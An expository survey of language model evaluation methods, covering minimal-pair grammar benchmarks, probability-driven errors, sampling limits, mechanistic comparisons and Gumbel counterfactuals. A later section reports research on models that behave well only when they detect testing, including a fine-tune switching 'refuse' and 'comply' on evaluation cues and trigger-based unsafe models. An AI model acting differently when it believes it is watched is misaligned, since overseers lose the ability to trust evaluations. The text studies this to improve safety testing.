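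Two later studies revised that conclusion and used different test sentences. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts that Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs only to predict the next word and got high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Their tests also included nonsense sentences, because in "the dogs in the house bark" a network could pick the right verb form by knowing that houses don't bark. Marvin and Linzen wrote controlled sentences rather than taking them from a corpus, so they could test constructions that people seldom write. LSTMs did poorly on some of these, such as "The farmer that the parents love swims".

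*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to much more of English grammar. The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same length, counted in vocabulary items, and differ in at most one item. To check the labels, 20 people chose the better sentence in five pairs from every set. The majority choice matched the label for 96.4% of pairs, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time.

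GPT-2, the best model tested, preferred the grammatical sentence in 81.5% of pairs. A model that predicted each word from only the four before it scored 61.2%, which indicates how well a model can do using only local word patterns. Accuracy varied widely with the type of grammatical contrast. On pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves/herself", GPT-2 scored 99.6% and individual people 97.5%. On pairs testing restrictions on forming questions, such as "Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?", GPT-2 scored 70.6% and people 84.9%.

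*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the objection about plausibility. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but its ungrammatical partner is equally odd, so the oddness cannot explain a difference in their probabilities. This answer doesn't address the lack of variety. A thousand sentences from one template provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests of a rule, and a high score on them may not carry over to sentences with another structure.

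Some pairs are also less minimal than others. "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over" differ in one position, but "clearly" and "ever" are separate words, each with its own frequency and meaning. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) bases the conclusion in its title on ten tasks on agreement and reflexive pronouns, where both versions of the critical word are forms of the same verb or pronoun. Pairs that swap in a different word, as with "clearly" and "ever", need more caution.

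Researchers have since built similar benchmarks for many other languages. According to *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), one of them, MultiBLiMP, covers 101 languages but tests only subject–verb agreement, which current models already handle well. The Ukrainian study therefore includes agreement as a control. If a strong model failed at it, the measurement would probably be at fault. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) extends the method from grammar to classification tasks in applied fields.

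### A theory of what minimal pairs measure

For years researchers justified minimal pairs informally. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derive the justification from assumptions about how text comes to be written. A writer has a message $m$ and either expresses it according to the grammar ($G=1$) or makes an error ($G=0$). The probability of a string $s$ is a sum over every message that could have led to it, with and without errors:

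$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}} P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m).$$

They treat the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. Each message then has exactly one grammatical string. A string is ungrammatical if it does not correctly express any message.

The theory also needs an account of errors. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues assume that errors are rare and usually produce something close to the intended string. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of an error and $K$ the number of different errors a writer could make at that point. If one message $m$ is by far the most likely source of both strings, a grammatical string $s$ and an ungrammatical string $s'$ one error away have the approximate probabilities

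$$P(s) \approx P(m), \qquad P(s') \approx \frac{\epsilon}{K}\,P(m).$$

Subtracting the logarithms gives $\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx \log(K/\epsilon)$. The probability of the message cancels, so the difference reflects only how much the error lowers the string's probability. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 20$, the grammatical string is 2,000 times as probable, a difference of 7.6 nats, whether the message is common or bizarre.

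Their formal definition of a minimal pair follows from this derivation. One string must express a message grammatically. The other must be ungrammatical, contain only one error, and very probably be a failed attempt at the same message.

To illustrate, they combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings. Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The theory can explain this because people on Earth usually write about one moon. Suppose the message about the moon has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the message about several moons $10^{-10}$. With the error penalty above, "The moon emerge" gets about $5\times10^{-10}$ as a garbled version of "The moon emerges". That is five times the probability of "The moons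 emerge", even though the model in this example penalizes errors as it should. Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" shows the penalty, because both strings come from the same message.

The example also shows that the definition is hard to meet. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings by pairing each grammatical string with every ungrammatical string that differs from it by one word. Their count includes "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", but a reader would take the second string as a slip for "The moon emerges", so the pair fails a strict reading of their condition on meaning. Changing the verb instead would not help much, since "The moons emerges" is also one word away from "The moon emerges". Placing both sentences after a passage about Jupiter, where several moons are likely, should reduce the problem.

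### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, from BLiMP and seven other collections. They measured the probabilities of the English sentences with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, and those of the Chinese sentences with Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B.

The theory predicts that the two log-probabilities in a pair should be correlated across pairs, because both depend on the same message. They were strongly correlated in both languages. This alone is weak evidence, since two sentences that share nearly all their words would probably have similar probabilities under almost any theory. The theory also predicts a weaker correlation when the meanings match less well. To test this, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues used a separate model to represent each sentence as a vector, then sorted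 the pairs into ten groups by the distance between their vectors. The correlation generally fell as the distance grew. But distance is only a proxy for difference in meaning, and sentences with fewer words in common also tend to have more distant vectors.

If the message cancels, a larger difference in log-probability should also accompany a larger difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The test used ratings of single sentences on a seven-point scale, with examples from linguistics papers in English and a syntax textbook in Chinese. The two differences correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened as the meanings diverged, as the theory predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of this. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in their distance in meaning, that Chinese speakers may judge acceptability somewhat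 differently, or that the Chinese vectors were poor. The Chinese collection also had only 213 pairs, so each of the ten groups had about 21 at most. That is too few to measure a correlation well, which leaves the predicted weakening largely untested in Chinese rather than refuted.

The last prediction is that probability should do a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when nobody has matched them. For a grammatical string $g$ and an unrelated ungrammatical string $u$, the messages no longer cancel:

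$$\frac{P(g)}{P(u)} \approx \frac{K}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{P(m_g)}{P(m_u)}.$$

If messages vary in probability by much more than an error lowers a sentence's probability, the message will often determine which of two sentences is more probable. For example, three grammatical sentences might have log-probabilities of −20, −30 and −40, and their ungrammatical partners −25, −34 and −43. The grammatical sentence is more probable in all three pairs. If each grammatical sentence is also compared with the partners of the others, the grammatical sentence is more probable in only six of nine comparisons, or 67%.

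That percentage is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The curve plots the share of grammatical sentences that score above each possible cut-off against the share of ungrammatical ones that do. The earlier ceiling of 75% for unpaired sentences is an AUC of 0.75, compared with about 80% accuracy on matched pairs. Both figures give the share of comparisons in which the grammatical sentence scores higher, so they can be compared directly. The gap of about five points is modest, but 0.75 was the best result among five scoring methods.

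### The dispute over comparison sentences

Critics take the poor separation as evidence against the models. The dispute began with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), which asked three OpenAI models whether individual sentences were grammatical. The models were often wrong, gave unstable answers and favoured "yes". Other researchers then measured probabilities for the same sentences in minimal pairs. Millière reports that the models scored at or near the maximum on most constructions. The exception was centre embedding, which nests one clause inside another, and people also did little better than chance on it.

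In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this comparison used different standards for people and models, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models only had to rank two. They argue that if probability reflects knowledge of grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off they could find classified about 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for another. They also argue that a model that needs a comparison sentence already differs from people, who can tell that a sentence breaks a rule without seeing a corrected version.

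Hu, Wilcox and colleagues answer that their theory predicts the failure to find a cut-off, even for a model that has learned the grammar. A good model of text has to give improbable messages low probabilities, so a strange but grammatical sentence will often get a lower probability than a familiar sentence with an error. They add that people's ratings of single sentences also depend on how plausible the meaning is. They say a fair test should suit the system taking it, since a task can place extra demands on one group and not on another. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes a similar point with the example of a student who knows the material but does badly in an exam because of nerves.

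The reply shows that the lack of a cut-off doesn't imply a lack of grammatical knowledge. It doesn't show that a model can recognise a single sentence as grammatical but strange, as people can. In a minimal-pair test, the researcher matches the sentences in meaning and knows where the error is. A correct preference therefore shows only that the model's probabilities are sensitive to that error, not that the model sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical. The theory also makes failures easy to excuse. When a model prefers the ungrammatical sentence, researchers can always blame poorly matched meanings, unless they measured the match beforehand.

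The claim that models cannot judge single sentences looks weaker than it did in 2023. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* finds that some model judgements that earlier work had marked as incorrect correlate with human judgements, and that certain reasoning models come close to idealised judgements when prompted to answer as expert syntacticians. Günther, Bornemann and colleagues, in *Of Apples and Oranges*, continue to argue that such comparisons need more experimental rigour. The two sides still disagree about what a preference between two sentences shows about grammar.

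### Predicting errors from probability

Minimal pairs control for the probability of a message. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) varied it instead. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with a single correct answer, such as reversing a list of words, and tested whether the models made more mistakes when the text was improbable. The probability of the text should not matter in these tasks, because the same procedure works for any words.

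McCoy and colleagues expected output probability to matter because the models learned by predicting text. By Bayes' rule, choosing the most probable output for an input means choosing the output that maximises $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$. Perfect knowledge of a cipher would leave only one possible output, but with imperfect knowledge several remain possible, and the more common text has an advantage. In one test the coded message read "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose that, given the model's imperfect knowledge of the cipher, the coded letters have a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.05 if it is "own", but the probability of the word itself in that position is 0.001 for "owl" and 0.1 for "own". The products are 0.0009 for "owl" and 0.005 for "own", so the calculation favours the wrong word.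 McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model carries out this calculation, only that its behaviour should resemble the result.

They varied the probability of the answer, starting with 100 sentences from an online news service. They made less probable versions by replacing words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens and kept the sentence grammatical. Then they shuffled most of the words to make the least probable versions. They used GPT-2 to check that the answers differed in probability but the coded inputs did not.

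| What varied | Task | GPT-4 accuracy, more probable case | GPT-4 accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Task | Applying 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) or 7/5 x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Output | Decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Joining first letters into a common or a rare word | 76% | 67% |
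| Input | Encoding a sentence in the 13-place cipher | 21% | 11% |

The shuffled sentences are ungrammatical as well as improbable, so either property could explain the lowest scores. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem in the test that the "owl" example comes from. They changed one word in each original sentence to a similar but unlikely word, keeping the sentence grammatical. Both models wrote the likelier word more often than the correct one. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the hypothesis predicted which mistake the models would make.

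The results for task frequency also include a good control. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 was much better at it. Ascending and descending order of numbers appear about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. If sorting backwards were simply harder, there should have been a similar gap for numbers. On ciphers, GPT-4 scored 82% for a shift of one letter and 76% for a shift of three, which are both common in web text, but 2% for a shift of two, which is rare. Frequency does not explain everything, though, because a shift of 13 is the most common by far and GPT-4 did worse on it than on one or three.

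*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for reasoning removes these effects by repeating some of the tasks on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared, but partly because the tasks had become too easy. When sorting was made harder by using only words that began with "i", o1-preview again did better at alphabetical than at reverse order. On acronyms it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Newer models would probably need even harder tasks before their accuracy showed a difference.

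*CipherBank* (2025) tested models including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found many errors in decoding names under two of its ciphers. Names are often improbable text, so this fits the pattern, but the benchmark did not vary the probability of the answer while keeping the cipher the same, so the names may have been hard for another reason. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a more controlled design, in which a model has to find the shift behind a random string of letters. Every shift from 0 to 25 is equally plausible, so each should come up about 4% of the time. If a model answered "13" in 40% of cases, the preference could not have come from the string.

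### Checks before interpreting a difference

The controls in these studies suggest the following checks. Each confound also tends to leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

| Possible confound | Control | Sign that it affected the result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Match the number of tokens | The model also prefers the shorter text when the shorter text is the wrong one |
| Word frequency | Test both words in both contexts | The same word wins in both contexts |
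| Plausibility of the message | Make the wrong text a likely slip for the right one | A familiar message with an error beats a strange message without one |
| Nearby words | Put nouns of the opposite number before the verb | Accuracy falls when the nearest noun has the wrong number |
| Meaning as a clue | Include nonsense sentences | Accuracy falls when the words no longer make sense together |
| Repeated templates | Use several structures for each rule | Scores for the same rule vary widely between structures |
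| Wrong labels | Have people judge a sample of pairs | People also choose the "wrong" sentence |
| Probability of the answer | Vary it while keeping the procedure the same | The mistakes are more common text than the correct answers |
| Familiarity of the task | Compare common and rare versions that need the same steps | The rare version fails although it is no more complex |
| A task that is too easy | Add harder items and count reasoning tokens | Accuracy is near 100% in both conditions but one takes many more tokens |

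## What behavioural results establish about a model

Even a carefully controlled set of sentences covers only a tiny part of what people type into a language model. To make a claim about the model from the results, a researcher has to say which population of inputs the sentences represent.

### The same model under different input distributions

Let $f(x)$ be whatever the researcher measures on input $x$. It could be the difference in log-probability within a minimal pair, or simply 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. A behavioural claim is then a claim about the average

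$$\mu_D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of input $x$ in the input distribution. The model determines $f$, but $D$ depends on who is using it and for what, so the average can change while the model stays the same.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a test set with hardly any toxic messages, for a model that some people address in little else. If a share $p$ of the inputs is toxic, and the model fails on toxic and other inputs at rates $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$, its overall failure rate is

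$$R = p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_0.$$

A model's overall failure rate depends on the population of inputs. Suppose the model fails on 20% of toxic inputs and 0.1% of the rest. On a test set with one toxic input in a thousand, it fails 0.12% of the time. For a group of users whose messages are 30% toxic, the rate is 6.1%, and for someone whose messages are 90% toxic, it is 18%.

A researcher who knows $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ can work out $R$ for a new population without running more tests. But $\ell_1$ is hard to measure when toxic inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is toxic, a test set of 3,000 inputs contains only about three toxic ones.

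### Sampling error and tests without failures

A test set is only a sample, even when it comes from the right population. The standard-error formula for repeated runs of one prompt also works for a sample of inputs. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 independent inputs right, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 88.1% to 91.9%.

The formula breaks down when a model makes no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of $m$ successes in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For 3,000 inputs,

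$$(1-\varepsilon)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If it were higher, more than 95% of test sets of this size would contain at least one failure. Srivastava derives the same relation in terms of the number of inputs needed. Finding a failure that occurs at rate $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\eta$ takes $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ independent inputs, or about $3/\varepsilon$ for a probability of 95%.

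A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, testers would need about 30 million inputs without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but sentences from the same template are not. If the 3,000 inputs came from 30 templates, and the model got either all or none of the sentences from each template right, the test would amount to 30 independent trials. The limit would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

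### What an average leaves out

Suppose a researcher tests two models on ten templates with 100 sentences each, and both have an overall accuracy of 90%. One model gets 90 sentences right on every template, while the other gets every sentence right on nine templates and every sentence wrong on the tenth.

The average score doesn't explain why a model failed on a particular sentence. Knowing the template would have been enough to predict the second model's failure, but it wouldn't have helped predict the first model's. Reporting the score for each template takes almost no extra work and shows which case applies, although it still doesn't explain how the model arrived at the wrong answer. These scores also help show how far the result generalises. If the ten templates are a sample of many possible ones, the second model's accuracy on new templates has a standard error of about 10 percentage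 points, roughly ten times the estimate from treating the 1,000 sentences as independent.

A high average can also hide failure on the few inputs that matter most to a theory. If only 30 of 1,000 agreement sentences contain an attractor, a program that matched every verb to the nearest noun would still score 97%. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a foundation model used to explain human thinking may fit the human data well overall but fail on the contrasts the original experiment was designed to test.

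### What experiments on inputs can show

Researchers set a model's input, so changing it is an experiment, as in the deletion test on the coffee prompt. The model can process both versions of a prompt from exactly the same starting state, so a single pair can show that the change made a difference in that case. Doctors can't make this comparison for a single patient, because they never observe the same person both with and without a drug at the same moment.

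For a claim about a class of inputs, the researcher averages the effect over the class:

$$\text{average effect} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x') - f(x)],$$

where $x'$ is the input after the change. This average can mislead in the same way as an accuracy score. If a change raises the log-probability of an answer by 2 nats on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 nats on the other half, the average effect is zero even though every output changed.

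Experiments on inputs can also refute a proposed process. If the model always matched the verb to the nearest noun, it would prefer "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model that gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.10 doesn't follow that rule. The nearest noun might still have some influence, which could be tested by replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets" and checking whether the probability of "are" goes up.

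A successful prediction is weaker evidence than a failed one, because other processes may predict the same result. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing a wider range of related effects and comparing several candidate models, including versions with some part removed. They think a match in a single model proves at most that such a model *could* produce the behaviour.

### Clock and Pizza: the same answers by different steps

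In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, where counting starts again from 0 after 58. The task is simple enough for researchers to write out complete algorithms for it, though these networks are not language models. After training, many networks represented the numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock face.

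The paper describes two ways of adding numbers on such a circle. The Clock algorithm adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, so the answer is 1. The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

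For inputs $a$ and $b$, the logits that the algorithms give to a candidate answer $c$ on one circle are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, or 30° on a 12-hour clock. The second cosine is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, so both algorithms usually choose it. But the extra factor in the Pizza algorithm shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. These are the logits for the correct answer to four sums that equal 8:

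| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre and the Pizza algorithm gives every answer a logit of 0. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, and the trained networks also combined several circles on which different pairs are far apart. Two of these networks, Model A with fixed attention weights and Model B with ordinary attention, both reached 100% accuracy, so comparing their answers would never reveal a difference.

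Models A and B differed in their logits. In Model A, the logit of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs, $a-b$. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is near 0 when the difference accounts for most of the variation in the logits, and near 1 when it accounts for hardly any. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Since the Clock formula does not depend on $a-b$, the outputs alone are evidence against Clock as an account of Model A. Intervening on the model's internals then gave more direct support for Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time in Model A's number vectors, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

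The claim that Model B uses the Clock algorithm is now in dispute. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several partial clues. One group of neurons might narrow the answer down to numbers about four apart, and several such groups together single out one number. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined Zhong and colleagues' published networks and trained hundreds more. In both kinds of network, they found the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm predicts, and they argue that the Clock algorithm does not arise naturally in practice. A simpler network that received the two number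 vectors side by side formed a torus, or ring doughnut, instead of a disc. The researchers place both shapes in one family because a disc is a flattened torus.

So whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description is. The case against Clock in Model A is unaffected, since both sides agree that the model does something else. The more general point doesn't depend on the dispute either, because the two formulas describe different calculations that can give the same answers.

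### Models that differ only on untested inputs

Clock and Pizza at least have different logits on the inputs that researchers tested. Two models could also have identical output distributions on every tested input and differ only on others. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, builds an argument about safety testing on this possibility. It concerns alignment, which here means that a model follows the intended norms in all situations, including those that nobody tests. The argument makes three assumptions:

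1. Testers observe the model on a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour may depend on a signal that correlates with being tested, such as the wording of its instructions.
3. There are two possible models that behave identically in the tested interactions and differently in others.

Therefore, no test using those interactions can do better than guessing which of the two models the testers have. The probability of a recorded conversation is the product of the probabilities of the testers' messages and of the model's replies. Both models give the replies the same probabilities, so each possible record is as likely under one model as under the other.

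The proof is valid, but the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The second assumption isn't needed, since a model that answered a single untested question differently would satisfy the theorem without any signal. The theorem also applies well beyond safety. For example, no finite set of minimal pairs can determine how a model treats every English sentence. The proof rules out certainty about all of a model's behaviour, which finite samples never provide.

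Tests can establish an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves, provided that testers draw the test inputs at random from those the model will meet in use. A model that misbehaves on 1% of those inputs has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 random tests. This limit could be wrong if the model can tell tests from real use, because it could then behave well in all of the tests and badly in much of its use.

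Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can diverge. Let $I$ be the mutual information between what the model can observe and whether it is being tested, when tests and real uses are equally likely. If $V$ is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of response between tests and use, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

With $I = 0.005$ nats, $V$ is at most 0.1, so a response that occurs in 1% of tests could occur in up to 11% of uses. If nothing the model observes distinguishes the two situations, $I$ and $V$ are both zero, and its average behaviour is the same in both. This result weakens the pessimistic reading of the theorem, because it gives a condition under which behavioural tests are informative. But the condition is demanding, since $I$ would have to be at most 0.0000005 nats to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points.

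One of the two demonstrations that accompany the theory is a simulation in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava. In tests, an agent that always avoids lava failed in 0.009% of runs, and one that takes shortcuts when the grid has no guardrails failed in 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%. The tests did not reveal this difference because every test layout had guardrails, while only half of the deployment layouts did. Ten runs on deployment layouts would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing the second agent.

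The other demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned it on about 1,500 examples to print a "refuse" label when its instructions described it as under evaluation and a "comply" label when they described it as deployed. With the same instructions as in training, it printed the right label for every new prompt. In 2,880 cases with reworded instructions, it printed the right label 15.9% of the time, and about two thirds of its outputs contained neither label.

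Santos-Grueiro uses this model to answer the objection that training favours simple behaviour and would therefore exclude such switches. The model does show that standard fine-tuning can install one. But the model learned the switch directly from its training data, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model would develop one while being trained for something else. The switch was also fragile, and testers who varied the wording of the instructions would have noticed the strange outputs. A switch that responded to subtler cues would be harder to find, which is one reason researchers also run audits for hidden behaviour.

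How severe these limits are depends on whether testers can choose their inputs. Srivastava considers a safe model and an unsafe one whose outputs differ only on certain trigger inputs. Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but 30% of inputs in use, and the unsafe model fails on every trigger. A random test set of 1,000 inputs contains no trigger about 90% of the time, and the two models then look the same. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the failure rate in use has an expected error of at least

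$$\frac{0.30}{4}\,(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.068,$$

or 6.8 percentage points, for at least one of the two models. For testers who choose each input in light of earlier results, the corresponding proof guarantees an error of only about 0.002 percentage points. To get a large guaranteed error against such testers, Srivastava has to assume that the unsafe behaviour depends on a cryptographic secret that is present in deployment and unavailable to them.

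### Forecasting rare behaviours from a smaller sample

Even if a developer draws test queries from the right population, they may have only a thousand for a model that will answer millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled reply shows the behaviour in question. A single safe reply reveals little about that probability.

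Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among $n$ future queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query.
2. Convert it into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$ and convert the score there back into a probability.

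The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that $-\log p$ falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 queries each have a failure probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the top 1 in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the top 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures, but a deployment of 100,000 would probably include a query that causes a failure about one time in ten.

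Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, $p$ was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute from log-probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they came that close in 72% of cases. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

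The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If 72% of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword such as "bleach", to allow for different wordings of the same instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

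The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If attackers change their queries in response to the model's refusals, or people start using the model for something new, the forecasts describe the wrong population of queries. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, so a forecast for billions of queries would go well beyond the range the researchers checked.

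Extrapolation can fail even when the distribution stays the same, because a sample may contain none of the distribution's extreme cases. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. About 90% of test sets with 1,000 queries would contain no example of the trick, so their ten highest scores would all come from ordinary queries and provide no evidence about it. A deployment of 100,000 queries would include about ten that use it. Some researchers try to estimate the probability of such rare outputs from a model's internals instead of extrapolating from its outputs.

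## Finding which parts of a model produced one prediction

Asking which parts of a model produced a prediction is an incomplete question unless it names an alternative prediction. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Choosing "are" over "is" concerns the number of the subject, choosing it over "were" concerns tense, and choosing it over "hung" concerns which verb to use. A different part of the model may be responsible for each choice.

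The usual measure is therefore a logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". As with "sugar" and "salt", a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, whatever the other tokens' logits are. The probability of "are" can be misleading because it also depends on those other logits. If some part of the model raises the logits of both verbs by 2, the probability of "are" goes up even though the part doesn't favor the plural form, while the logit difference stays the same. Probabilities also bunch up near 1. If "are" and "is" were the only options, logit differences of 8 and 10 would give "are" probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99995, which are hard to tell apart on a graph.

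However, a logit difference ignores every other token. If an intervention gave "the" a probability of 0.99 but left the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities at 20 to 1, the logit difference would not change. Looking at the whole output distribution as well helps catch such effects.

### Separating the logits from the random draw

The logits explain why a token was likely, but which token a model samples also depends on chance. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the two with a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token $i$ with logit $z_i$, the sampler draws an independent random number $U_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and picks the token

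$$\arg\max_i\,(z_i + U_i).$$

This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in the numbers $U_i$, so anyone who saves them can reuse them to repeat the draw on a changed model.

For the coffee prompt, the logits are 5 for "sugar", 2 for "salt" and 0 for "soap". Adding noise values of −0.5, 3.1 and 0.4 gives totals of 4.5, 5.1 and 0.4, so the output is "salt". If a change inside the model raises the logit of "sugar" to 6, the same noise gives totals of 5.5, 5.1 and 0.4, and the output is "sugar". Drawing new samples from the changed model would show that the probability of "salt" falls from 0.047 to 0.018, but not that the change would have altered this particular output.

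Usually nobody has recorded the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it by sampling noise values that would have produced the observed text. In the coffee example, 62% of the noise patterns that give "salt" would give "sugar" after the change, and the rest would still give "salt". So "salt" has a counterfactual probability of 0.38, far above 0.018. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that actually occurred. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) treats a related property as an advantage because it keeps the two texts consistent. For example, if a model samples "A" at odds of 0.6 to 0.4 and a change improves them to 0.7 to 0.3, the counterfactual token is still "A". *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the effect to control how closely a new version of a student's writing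 resembles a reference text, by replaying noise recovered from that text.

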